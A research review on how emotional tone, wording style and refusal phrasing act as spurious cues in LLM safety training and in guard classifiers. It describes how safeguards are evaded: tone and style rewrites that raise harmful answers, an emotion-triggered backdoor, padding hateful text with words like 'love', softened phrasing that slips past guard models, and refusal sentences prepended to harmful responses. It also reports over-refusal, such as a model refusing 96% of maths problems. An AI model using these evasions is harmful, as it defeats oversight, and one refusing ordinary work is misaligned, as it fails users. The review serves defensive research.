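# Emotional tone as a spurious cue for harmlessness in safety training

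## What it means for refusal to depend on tone

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers want each refusal to depend on what the user asks for. But every request also has an emotional tone, the feeling or social attitude (such as cheerfulness, fear, politeness or hostility) that its wording conveys apart from its content. A model that learns from examples can come to treat that tone as a sign that a request is harmful or harmless.

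Suppose a gardener writes that everything in the greenhouse is dead or dying, that the place looks like a morgue, and asks what is killing the tomatoes. Another user, cheerful and full of thanks, asks for ten glowing reviews of a café he has never visited, to post under ten different names. A model should answer the gardener. It ought to decline to write the reviews or offer something else, because they would be a small fraud on everyone who reads them. A model that judged these requests by tone alone would refuse the gardener and write the reviews.

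The tone of a request can be described by its valence, arousal and politeness. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling or piece of wording is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. The gardener's message has unpleasant valence and fairly low arousal. If it were written in a panic, the valence would stay the same but the arousal would be higher. Politeness is the consideration that wording shows to the person addressed, and it varies separately from both. A letter of condolence is polite and sad, and a threat can also be polite. Researchers often change several of these at once. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in eleven styles, including polite, fearful, flattering, mournful and threatening ones, and report that this raised the rate of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points.

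### How safety training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model already refuses requests sometimes, and safety training strengthens and extends this tendency. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three base models. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35% and Mistral-7B refused 16%.

It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then adjust the model's parameters so that those responses become more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to minimise, in slightly simplified notation, as

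L = α · Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a)

Here x_h is a harmful request and y_r is its refusal, while x_b is a benign request and y_a is its answer. The penalty ℓ shrinks as the model gives the desired response more probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight refusals get relative to answers.

The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. *RISA* (2026) recounts that the developers of InstructGPT fitted a separate reward model to human rankings of responses, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring ones. A later method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the pairs without a reward model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent recipe of this kind, with over 100,000 pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. The safety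 pairs are meant to teach the model which categories of request to refuse. Training towards human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate, so the Index developers used refusals that the model had generated itself.

The formula above contains requests and responses but no definition of harm, so any property of the requests that helps predict the right response will lower the penalty. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training on one request and its response also raises the probability of that response to other requests, roughly in proportion to a mathematical measure of their similarity to the first. Training a model to refuse a toxic request therefore also makes it more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble it.

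Xue and colleagues tested whether a model learns to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest, including harmless events and stock openings such as "Can you help me". Their Llama-3 model refused under 4% of these remnants before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. With α at 0.2, which gave harmless examples most of the weight, it still refused 71%. Loose paraphrases that dropped some of the original detail lowered the rate to 45%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse in response to harmless parts of a request, but because the remnants keep both the topic and the phrasing of the original, it doesn't show how much each contributes.

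### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a cue and fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that shortcuts explain many seemingly separate failures of neural networks. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows very well on grass but fail to recognise one on a beach, because it relied largely on the grass. Animals also learn shortcuts, which psychologists who study them already called unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a painted maze but were smelling the paint.

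Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because the test examples usually come from the same distribution as the training examples. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes moved. For tone, the equivalent of moving the shapes is testing with a cheerful request for help with fraud or a morbid question about tomatoes. If most harmful requests in a training set sound hostile, a model that has learned to refuse hostility will score well on a test set built the same way.

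It is less clear which correlations count as spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argued that in tasks that require understanding language, every simple correlation between a single input feature and the label is spurious, because meaning depends on how features combine. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) tested that proposal on a toy model of restaurant reviews in which "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with praise. Replacing the pizza with a film leaves a review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" usually does not. Eisenstein concluded that almost every feature will correlate with the label to some degree, and that only domain knowledge can identify the correlations that threaten reliability. If hostile wording appears mostly in the refused requests in the training data, a model could therefore learn to use tone as a shortcut.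 Finding out whether it has requires changing the tone of requests and checking whether the refusals change.

### The equal-content test

Let a request have content c and tone t. Refusal is independent of tone if, for every content c and every pair of tones t and t′,

P(refuse | c, t) = P(refuse | c, t′)

This is related to counterfactual invariance, a condition that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues define in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some property Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Their condition applies to the prediction for each individual text, but a chatbot can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, so comparing refusal probabilities makes more sense here.

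The equality has to hold for each content separately, because a grim tone could make a model refuse more medical questions and fewer financial ones without changing the average. Comparing the refusal rates of cheerful and hostile requests in a log of real conversations isn't enough either, because the hostile users may be asking for more harmful things. Veitch and colleagues show that invariance leaves a statistical signature in observational data, but a predictor can have this signature without being invariant. A more direct check is to rewrite the same request in different tones and compare how often the model refuses each version.

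In practice, it is hard to change a request's tone while holding its content c fixed. Someone who rewrites a request to sound frightened will tend to add a reason for the fear, and that reason is content. The rewrite may also change the grammar. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2026) found that all 16 models tested gave more harmful answers when a request took some grammatical form other than a direct command, so if a tone rewrite also turns a command into a question, part of its effect may come from the question form. Small differences in stated purpose matter too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a dry technical question but refused an equally unemotional version that sought the same information and made its purpose slightly more explicit.

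### The two errors that a tone shortcut predicts

Suppose a model has learned that pleasant wording goes with harmless requests and grim wording with harmful ones. It will answer some harmful requests because they sound pleasant, and refuse some harmless ones because they sound grim. This rule can survive training because it gives the right result whenever tone and content agree.

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) documented both errors in models that take images as well as text. The cue was the opening word of the question, which has little to do with emotion. In one safety dataset, one opening word appeared in over 80% of the safe questions, and another appeared only in unsafe ones. When the researchers rephrased unsafe requests to begin with the word typical of safe questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 29% of them, up from almost none. It also refused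 harmless requests that began with the word typical of unsafe questions. Tone could work in the same way, though it is harder to swap than one word because it is spread over a whole message.

If the model's rule were simply "unpleasant means harmful", it would apply to fear and grief as well as hostility. The model should then refuse a frightened or mournful version of a harmful request more often than a neutral one. If it refused those versions less often, that would be evidence against the rule, though the model would still fail the equal-content test.

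### When tone is legitimate evidence

Models have good reason to consider tone when deciding whether to refuse. A threat shows what the speaker means to do, and under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should politely refuse a user who has expressed a clear intent to harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Distress can matter just as much, since a question about the safe dose of a medicine may call for a different answer when it comes from someone in despair than when a nurse asks it in passing. In its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Tone provides some of the information the assistant needs to do this.

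On the other side, tone is very cheap to change. The point is easiest to see in terms of odds. Observing a tone t should multiply the odds that a user means harm by

P(t | harmful intent) / P(t | harmless intent)

This ratio is large for a sincere threat, since people with harmless purposes seldom make one. It can't safely be set far below one for cheerfulness, because anyone who wants a harmful answer can sound cheerful, and will have a reason to once people know it works. A threat can therefore justify more refusal even if cheerfulness doesn't justify less. The argument about threats doesn't extend to unpleasant tones in general, because grief, bluntness and gallows humour are weak evidence of whether a person means harm.

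Both considerations fit into a stricter version of the test. Add the user's intent i and the context k, and require that

P(refuse | c, i, k, t) = P(refuse | c, i, k, t′)

Dependence on tone is spurious only if it remains when intent and context are held fixed. Veitch and colleagues say that analysts must judge for each use whether a dependence is spurious, and this condition is one way to do so. Its weakness is that a model cannot observe intent directly and must infer it from the wording, including the tone. Yuan and colleagues concede that their intent labels, which they assigned from the prompt alone, are somewhat subjective.

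The clearest evidence should therefore come from requests for which intent hardly matters. The tomato question is harmless whoever asks it, and some instructions would be dangerous to give anyone. Tone shouldn't affect the response in either case, so a gap in refusal rates between tones counts against the model. Dual-use requests, which have both proper and harmful applications, fall in between, and a gap may be reasonable for them.

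Developers can also make the decision to refuse depend less on the user's intent. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced the choice between complying and refusing with a reward equal to the helpfulness of the response multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets zero reward, whatever the tone of the request. The scoring models still read the request along with the response, so the design reduces but does not eliminate the risk that the model learns to treat tone as a sign of harmlessness.

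### Why both errors need measuring

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model). The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes false refusals to overly cautious safety training and cites research that traces them to superficial features of language.

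Either number can look excellent even when the model is useless. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* notes that a model can be safe if it refuses everything. Xue and colleagues came close to producing such a model. They fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on refusals together with Alpaca, a general collection of harmless instructions, and its attack success rate on three benchmarks fell from 80–86% to below 2%. But the fine-tuned model also refused 96% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, up from none before fine-tuning. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a milder trade-off across several model families, in which instruction tuning lowers attack success but also raises refusals of benign prompts.

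Both the attack success rate and the false refusal rate are needed to tell how tone affects refusal. If politeness raises attack success, it may have weakened the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have made the model more likely to answer any request, in which case false refusals should fall as well. A study that tests only harmful requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

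Measured refusal rates also depend on how a study judges responses. Xue and colleagues searched for stock phrases of refusal. Klerings and colleagues used a classifier and counted a success if any one of ten attempts produced a harmful answer. Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 label responses as ethical or unethical. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and it is safer to compare tones within a single study. Even then, if the only labels are compliance and refusal, a gentle reply that points a distressed user to help and leaves out the requested details may count as a refusal.

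## How training data can teach a model that pleasant wording is safe

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests, 500 harmful and 500 harmless. Of the harmful requests, 450 sound grim and 50 sound pleasant, while 50 of the harmless ones sound grim and 450 sound pleasant. A rule that refused every grim request and answered every pleasant one would be right on 900 of the 1,000 requests without considering what the users were asking for.

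A language model can also use the content of a request, so it probably wouldn't rely on tone alone, but tone would still improve its predictions. If tone t and content are independent given the label, tone multiplies the content-based odds that a request is harmful by the ratio introduced earlier, P(t | harmful) / P(t | harmless), known as the likelihood ratio.

Pleasant wording appears in 10% of the harmful requests and 90% of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio for harm is 1 to 9. For grim wording the ratio is 9 to 1. Suppose the content of a request alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is harmful (80%). Pleasant wording lowers those odds to 4 to 9 (about 31%), and grim wording raises them to 36 to 1 (about 97%). If the model refuses any request it rates above 50%, it will refuse the grim version and answer the pleasant one.

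| Probability of harm from content alone | With pleasant wording | With grim wording |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.99% |
| 80% | 31% | 97% |
| 20% | 3% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

As the table shows, tone matters most when the content is ambiguous. With a cut-off at a 50% chance of harm, pleasant wording gets an answer for any request that the content alone puts between 50% and 90%, and grim wording gets a refusal for any request between 10% and 50%. A model that classified content perfectly would put every request at 0% or 100%, and multiplying the odds by 9 or 1/9 would not change those probabilities. Using tone would not improve its answers, so training would not reinforce the cue. A real model is sometimes unsure, and it would make fewer mistakes on this training set by using tone.

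The independence assumption means that, among both harmful and harmless requests, those whose content looks most harmful are no grimmer in tone than the rest. Real requests probably violate this assumption, because questions about violent crime tend to sound grim whether a criminal or a historian asks them. If 90% of both the harmful and the harmless questions on that topic sound grim, the likelihood ratio within the topic is 1, and tone carries no information about harm. A model that still applied the ratio of 9 would count the grimness of the topic twice, once as content and again as tone.

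The ratio also comes from the training set and may not hold elsewhere. Suppose that after the model's release, everyone with a harmful request writes pleasantly, while harmless users write as they did before. Pleasant wording now has a ratio of 1 to 0.9, so a request that started with an 80% chance of being harmful should rise to about 82%, but the model would still rate it at 31%.

### Imbalances in real datasets

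The 450-to-50 split is invented. Nobody seems to have published a count of emotional tones in a safety training set, although there are audits of the wording in two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Researchers have found imbalances in other features, some more extreme than 9 to 1.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted labels in two datasets used to train guard models, the separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as harmful or safe. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A response can apologise and then give harmful instructions, but a classifier trained on WildGuardMix never sees a response to a harmful prompt labelled as both a refusal and harmful. The likelihood ratio of harmful to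 unharmful for a refusal phrase is then zero, which, taken literally, would outweigh any evidence from the rest of the response.

This imbalance comes from how developers collect the data. Feng and colleagues explain that developers often get unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without safety training. Tone could become unbalanced in a similar way, because harmful and harmless requests also tend to come from different sources. For instance, one widely used safety set consists of questions that people wrote while trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, and researchers commonly mix it with the everyday instructions in Alpaca. Any difference in tone between the two sources would then predict the label.

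In VLGuard, a safety dataset of questions about images, Chen and colleagues found that the first word of a question predicts whether the response is an answer or a refusal. Their results for harmless questions are the clearest evidence that a model's reliance on this word comes from training. Before safety fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.4% of VLGuard's harmless questions, and it refused the same share after the researchers reworded them to begin with the word typical of unsafe questions. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, it refused 4% of the original questions and 92% of the reworded ones.

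The results for harmful questions are harder to interpret. The researchers reworded each question three ways, each time beginning with the word typical of safe questions, and counted a success if any version drew a harmful answer. The fine-tuned model's attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 55%. But the rate for the model without safety fine-tuning also rose, from 64% to 90%, so some of the effect existed before the fine-tuning or came from the extra attempts. Two further checks support the opening word as an explanation. Paraphrases without it remained ineffective against the fine-tuned model, and blanking it out in a harmful question made refusal much more likely. The effect was also far weaker in models that Chen and colleagues made safer by unlearning, which removes harmful knowledge without training on refusals.

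Whether a model learns to treat pleasant wording as safe depends on the dataset, because an imbalance can also make such wording a sign of harm. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, a model learned to refuse harmless remnants that included polite openings. The researchers also compared a Llama-2 model's internal activations for such remnants and for harmless user questions after safety fine-tuning. The questions that the model refused lay closer to the remnants than the questions it answered did. If the harmful requests in a training set are mostly courteous and the harmless ones mostly curt, a model could learn to distrust courtesy.

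### Styles learned from harmless requests

A model may not need any harmful examples to learn this kind of shortcut. Many requests contain a phrase that sets the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) calls these phrases style patterns. They occur both in harmless requests and in the harmful requests that researchers use to test models.

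To measure the effect of style phrases, Xiao and colleagues collected harmful queries from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core, using only words from the original. This gave 2,134 queries, each with and without its style phrase. They gave both versions to 36 models from seven families and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The attack success rate was higher with the style phrase in 32 of the 36 models. The increase was largest in the Mistral family, while some Gemma and Llama models showed little increase or even a decrease. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the effect.

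Two further measurements suggest where the effect comes from. Xiao and colleagues compared how much attention each model gave to the style phrase and to the harmful core. Attention is the set of weights by which a model draws on earlier words as it processes text. Models that gave relatively more attention to the style phrase tended to show a larger rise in attack success, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.456, but this relationship was absent on two of the seven benchmarks. Attention weights are a disputed guide to why a model behaves as it does, as the researchers acknowledge. They also examined the OLMo models, whose instruction-tuning data is public. Style phrases that had raised attack success shared more word pairs with that data than did the phrases in queries that remained unsuccessful.

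The comparison has a weakness, because removing the phrase changes more than style. It often leaves a fragment of the original request, and sometimes the removed words include a demand for detailed instructions, which is part of what the user wants. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by adding styles to 50 hand-picked harmful requests, and its results show that the form of the answer clearly matters. On average across the 36 models, asking for a list, the plainest format, raised attack success by only 1.5 percentage points, while asking for a news story raised it by 13 and asking for Shakespearean English by 29.

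Xiao and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they trace to *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability when it first learns to predict text, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. Xiao and colleagues extend this to safety. If a model sees a style in many harmless requests that receive helpful answers, it may learn to answer requests in that style without learning why some of them should be refused. This extension needs its own test, because a model could learn a format from later training and still judge harm by content.

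For that test, the researchers took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, reduced each to its core, and rewrote them in several styles, including one that asked for lists and one that asked for poems. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers dropped any that touched on safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version and then gave it the 2,134 harmful queries in the same styles. Every version raised attack success somewhat, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does, but the increase was much larger when the harmful query matched the style of the training data. Replacing part of the styled data with plain instructions made this increase smaller.

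With larger fine-tuning sets of 10,000 examples per style, attack success on queries in the training style rose by 28 percentage points for lists, 39 for poems and 57 for legal documents. A method called SafeStyle prevented this increase by including 50 refusals in the same style in the training data.

Unlike the example of 1,000 requests, these fine-tuning sets contained only harmless requests, so the list format did not separate harmful requests from harmless ones within them. The model became more willing to answer harmful list requests because it had practised answering harmless ones. Similarly, if most people in ordinary instruction data sound pleasant, a model could learn from that data to associate pleasant wording with helpful answers, even when its safety data is perfectly balanced.

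In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested a model trained on list requests with harmful queries that asked for a list in different words. Attack success still rose substantially. The increase was considerably smaller when the training and test requests shared an opening word but not the request for a list. The model had evidently learned to respond more to the meaning of the style phrase than to its exact words. A cheerful tone has no fixed wording either, so this result makes a tone shortcut more plausible than the VLGuard result does alone.

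### How the wording of refusals contributes

The responses in training examples, like the requests, influence which cues a model learns. *Refuse without Refusal* isolates the effect of the responses by keeping the requests the same and changing the refusals. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, each refusal began with a stock apology and then explained what was wrong with the request. Another version kept only the explanation.

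They then tested the models on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that share words with harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of these questions after training on the full refusals and 71% after training on explanations alone. With explanations alone, the share of harmful requests it answered stayed at 2% on one benchmark but rose from 2% to 6% on another.

*Refuse without Refusal* attributes the difference to repetition. The same stock sentence follows many different harmful requests, so the model can learn to produce it in response to whatever surface features those requests share, whereas an explanation has to fit the particular request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of the harmless questions when the explanations in its training data named the harmful act, but 66% when they referred vaguely to "such a request", which supports this account. Two datasets with the same mixture of tones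 could therefore teach a model to rely on tone to different degrees.

Related evidence suggests that safety training changes little beyond the opening of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models before and after safety training on a set of harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the difference was in the first few tokens. A model can look safe once it has learned to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot". The decision to use that phrase isn't necessarily shallow too, because a model could process the whole request carefully before it produces its first word.

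### Fine-tuning experiments that vary emotional tone

None of the experiments so far varies the emotion in a request. Chen and colleagues varied question words, and Xiao and colleagues varied the format of the answer. A user can ask for a list cheerfully or furiously. Their results show that fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts based on features that have little to do with harm, but not whether emotional tone is one of those features.

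Models can learn to respond to the emotional tone of a request. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* that fine-tuning can tie a chosen response to the emotional style of requests, even when the requests share no particular words. The researchers planted that link deliberately and the response was not a refusal, so the result shows only that tone can serve as a cue.

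The closest experiment on refusal is in Cheung and Yang (2026), *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They used GPT-4o to produce three versions of one collection of real conversations. The first had warmer replies. The second had less agreeable users, meaning more sceptical and blunt, but kept the original replies. The third combined disagreeable users with warm replies meant to ease tension. Cheung and Yang then fine-tuned four models on each version and tested them on 300 harmful requests.

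Training on warmer replies alone raised attack success above its starting level in two of the four models. Training on calming replies to disagreeable users brought it below that level in all four. Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth weakens safety because warm replies in ordinary data nearly always go along with what the user wants, and that training on warmth under pressure breaks the link between warmth and compliance. However, after correction for multiple comparisons, the combined training did significantly better than warm replies alone on these 300 requests only for Llama-3.1-8B. That model had answered 94% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so it had very little safety training to preserve.

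The scoring adds to the doubt. Cheung and Yang counted a response as harmful if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Replies that aim to calm an irritable user are likely to include apologies, and the search can count those apologies as refusals. They also did not measure false refusals, so the safer models may just have become more reluctant to answer anything. Most importantly, they did not vary the tone of the harmful test requests. Their experiment shows that the social tone of training conversations can affect how often a model refuses, but not whether the model treats pleasant and unpleasant requests differently.

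A larger study found no such loss of safety. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations with the replies rewritten to be warmer. The warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench about as often as the originals did. The two studies differed in their test requests, the amount of training and most of the models, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote only the replies, so their training data did not link the user's tone to harm.

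Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on plain factual questions, and by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The models' accuracy came to depend more on whether the user expressed sadness, even though the training left the users' messages unchanged. Refusal could change in the same way, but the AdvBench test would not have shown this because it used no emotional versions of the requests.

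No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether training data with a lopsided mix of tones teaches a model to rely on tone when deciding what to refuse. Such an experiment would train two copies of one model on the same 1,000 requests, with tone split 450 to 50 for one copy and evenly for the other. Both copies would then receive new requests, each written in a pleasant and a grim version. If the lopsided data teaches a tone shortcut, the first copy's refusals should differ more between the two versions, for both harmful and harmless requests.

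## Safety filters misled by friendly or apologetic words

In addition to a model's own refusals, developers use guard models and other filters for protection. These filters also learn from labelled examples and can pick up the same kinds of shortcut. They are easier to study than refusals because a researcher can add friendly or apologetic words to a clearly harmful text and see whether the label changes.

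### Hate-speech classifiers and the word "love"

Researchers found this weakness in social media filters years before chatbots came into wide use. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from published work. Two were trained on Wikipedia comments and used short character sequences as features. The other five were trained on tweets and used whole words. The researchers scored each classifier with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful messages it catches with the share of its flagged messages that are hateful.

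The six classifiers that sorted messages into two classes scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on test messages from the same source as their training data, but only between 0.11 and 0.51 on messages from other sources. Part of the gap comes from differences in what was labeled, such as personal attacks in one dataset and racism and sexism in another. When the researchers retrained the different designs on the same dataset, all performed about equally well, so the data mattered more than the design.

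The classifiers also mistook coarse language for hatred. The researchers tested five of them on offensive but non-hateful tweets, and four labelled only 23% to 40% of the tweets as non-hateful. The fifth got 89% right, but only because it had a small vocabulary and had learned to associate unknown words with harmless messages. Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, made similar mistakes. Adding a swear word raised its score for "I love you" from 0.02 to 0.77, and for "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82. Google defined toxicity as rudeness or disrespect that might drive people out of a discussion, which is broader than hatred but hardly covers an emphatic declaration of love.

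Gröndahl and colleagues tested the opposite error by adding 10 to 50 random words to the end of each hateful test message. The words came either from a list of common English words or from the harmless messages in the training data. In a separate test, they removed the spaces between words and added only the word "love". The table gives the F1 scores. For some classifiers, the score before the change differed slightly between the two tests.

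| Classifier | Unchanged | Common words added | Words from harmless messages added | "Love" added and spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.75 → 0.52 |
| Character-based neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 → 0.55 |
| Word-based CNN+GRU network, hateful tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.36 → 0.01 |
| Word-based CNN+GRU network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.79 → 0.00 |
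| Word-based CNN+GRU network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.78 → 0.00 |
| Word-based LSTM network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.74 → 0.00 |
| Word-based logistic regression, three classes of tweet | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.00 |

Most of the effect in the last column comes from the missing spaces, so the column is weaker evidence about tone than it appears. A word-based classifier splits a message at the spaces and looks up each piece in its vocabulary. Without spaces, it finds a single unknown item, and the label depends on what it happened to learn about unknown items. Removing the spaces alone cut the scores of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less, and those of the two character-based ones to 0.54 and 0.56. Adding "love" made little further difference.

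The added words are better evidence, because they left the original message intact. The simplest word-based classifiers give each word a weight and add up the weights:

score = b + Σ wᵢ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of times word i appears, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The classifier labels a message hateful if the score is above zero. Suppose b is 0, an insult has a weight of +3, and "love", "garden" and other pleasant words have weights of −0.2 each. A message containing only the insult scores +3 and is labeled hateful. Adding 20 pleasant words lowers the score to −1, so the message passes even though it still contains the insult.

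Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but most of them failed too. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that such classifiers rely on "prevalence instead of presence". Hateful material makes an ordinary message hateful, but kind words don't make a hateful message ordinary, and standard classifiers don't account for this difference.

Adding common English words hurt most of the classifiers almost as much as adding warm ones. The effect depended on the training data. The three-class classifier barely changed, probably because most of its non-hateful training messages were offensive, so ordinary words were not typical of them. Most of the two-class classifiers recovered after retraining on messages with innocuous words added. The LSTM network's score, for example, rose from 0.15 to 0.69.

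In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues made the search for such weaknesses part of training. They began with a classifier trained on 11 public datasets and asked annotators to write messages that would fool it. They then added these messages to the training data, trained a new classifier and had the annotators try to fool that one. After four rounds, the new dataset held 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

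In the second round, the annotators worked from a list of ways to disguise hatred. One was to use positive terms, because classifiers often passed hateful messages that contained the word "love". A second list covered harmless messages that classifiers tended to flag, such as casual swearing. From this round on, half of the entries were copies of other entries, lightly edited to reverse the label. Some edits made a message harmless by changing its sentiment from negative to positive. Such pairs could strengthen the link between pleasant words and harmlessness, so the dataset also needed hateful messages in pleasant words.

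The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three, even though the annotators were becoming more skilled. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test messages, rose from 60% to 95%. After one round of new data, the classifier was right on 91% of HateCheck's hateful messages but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower score on harmless messages than before. The final classifier was right on 95% of the hateful messages and 93% of the harmless ones. Vidgen and colleagues warn that some of their annotators' tricks resembled HateCheck's tests. The figures also combine every kind of trick, so they don't show how much of the gain came from hateful messages phrased in positive terms.

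### Blunt and indirect prompts

Guard models are now usually language models that can take context into account, but wording still affects their judgments. Tone in the prompt and tone in the response need separate tests because they come from different sources. A user may soften the wording of a prompt to hide a harmful purpose, while the protected model writes the response and has learned to apologise when it refuses.

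The most direct evidence about prompts concerns bluntness. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Language models and human annotators checked that the three versions of each request asked for the same thing. Karne set each guard model's threshold so that the model flagged 1% of a large sample of harmless prompts, then measured how many harmful requests it flagged.

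| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Gemma-4-31B, the protected model, had the same weakness. It answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form, and the guards let through between 153 and 321 of these. Classifiers trained on Gemma's internal activations missed a similar number. A guard that relies on the same cue as the model will mostly catch requests that the model would have refused anyway.

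Another experiment tested whether bluntness itself changes a guard's verdict. Karne measured the average difference between Qwen3Guard's internal activations for blunt and indirect requests, then added that difference to the activations while the guard processed an indirect request. Among the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text had not changed. Adding a difference computed from harmless requests alone raised the share nearly as much, which suggests that the guard had learned to treat bluntness as a sign of harm.

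Explicitness and emotional tone can vary separately, since a blunt request can still be cheerful. Softer phrasing often sounds friendlier, so the two may change together in practice, but Karne's results don't show how a guard would treat a cheerful version of a blunt request. They do show that training can weaken a guard's dependence on wording. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness, the guard's detection of the requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%.

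### Refusals and apologies in the response

Feng and colleagues found that refusals in WildGuardMix and GR-Train are almost always labeled "unharmful", then tested whether guards treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety. They added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left everything else unchanged.

Their measure, the detection failure rate, is

DFR = (1/N) Σₓ maxₚ I(x, p)

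where N is the number of harmful responses in the test, 282 in the main one. I(x, p) is 1 if the guard labels response x harmful on its own but unharmful with sentence p in front, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried three refusal sentences on each response and counted a failure if any of them changed the label. Responses that the guard had missed from the start stay in N but can't count as failures.

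WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, had a detection failure rate of 37.72% with the refusal sentences and 0.71% with three control sentences that refused nothing. Without any added sentences, it caught only 67% of the harmful responses, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

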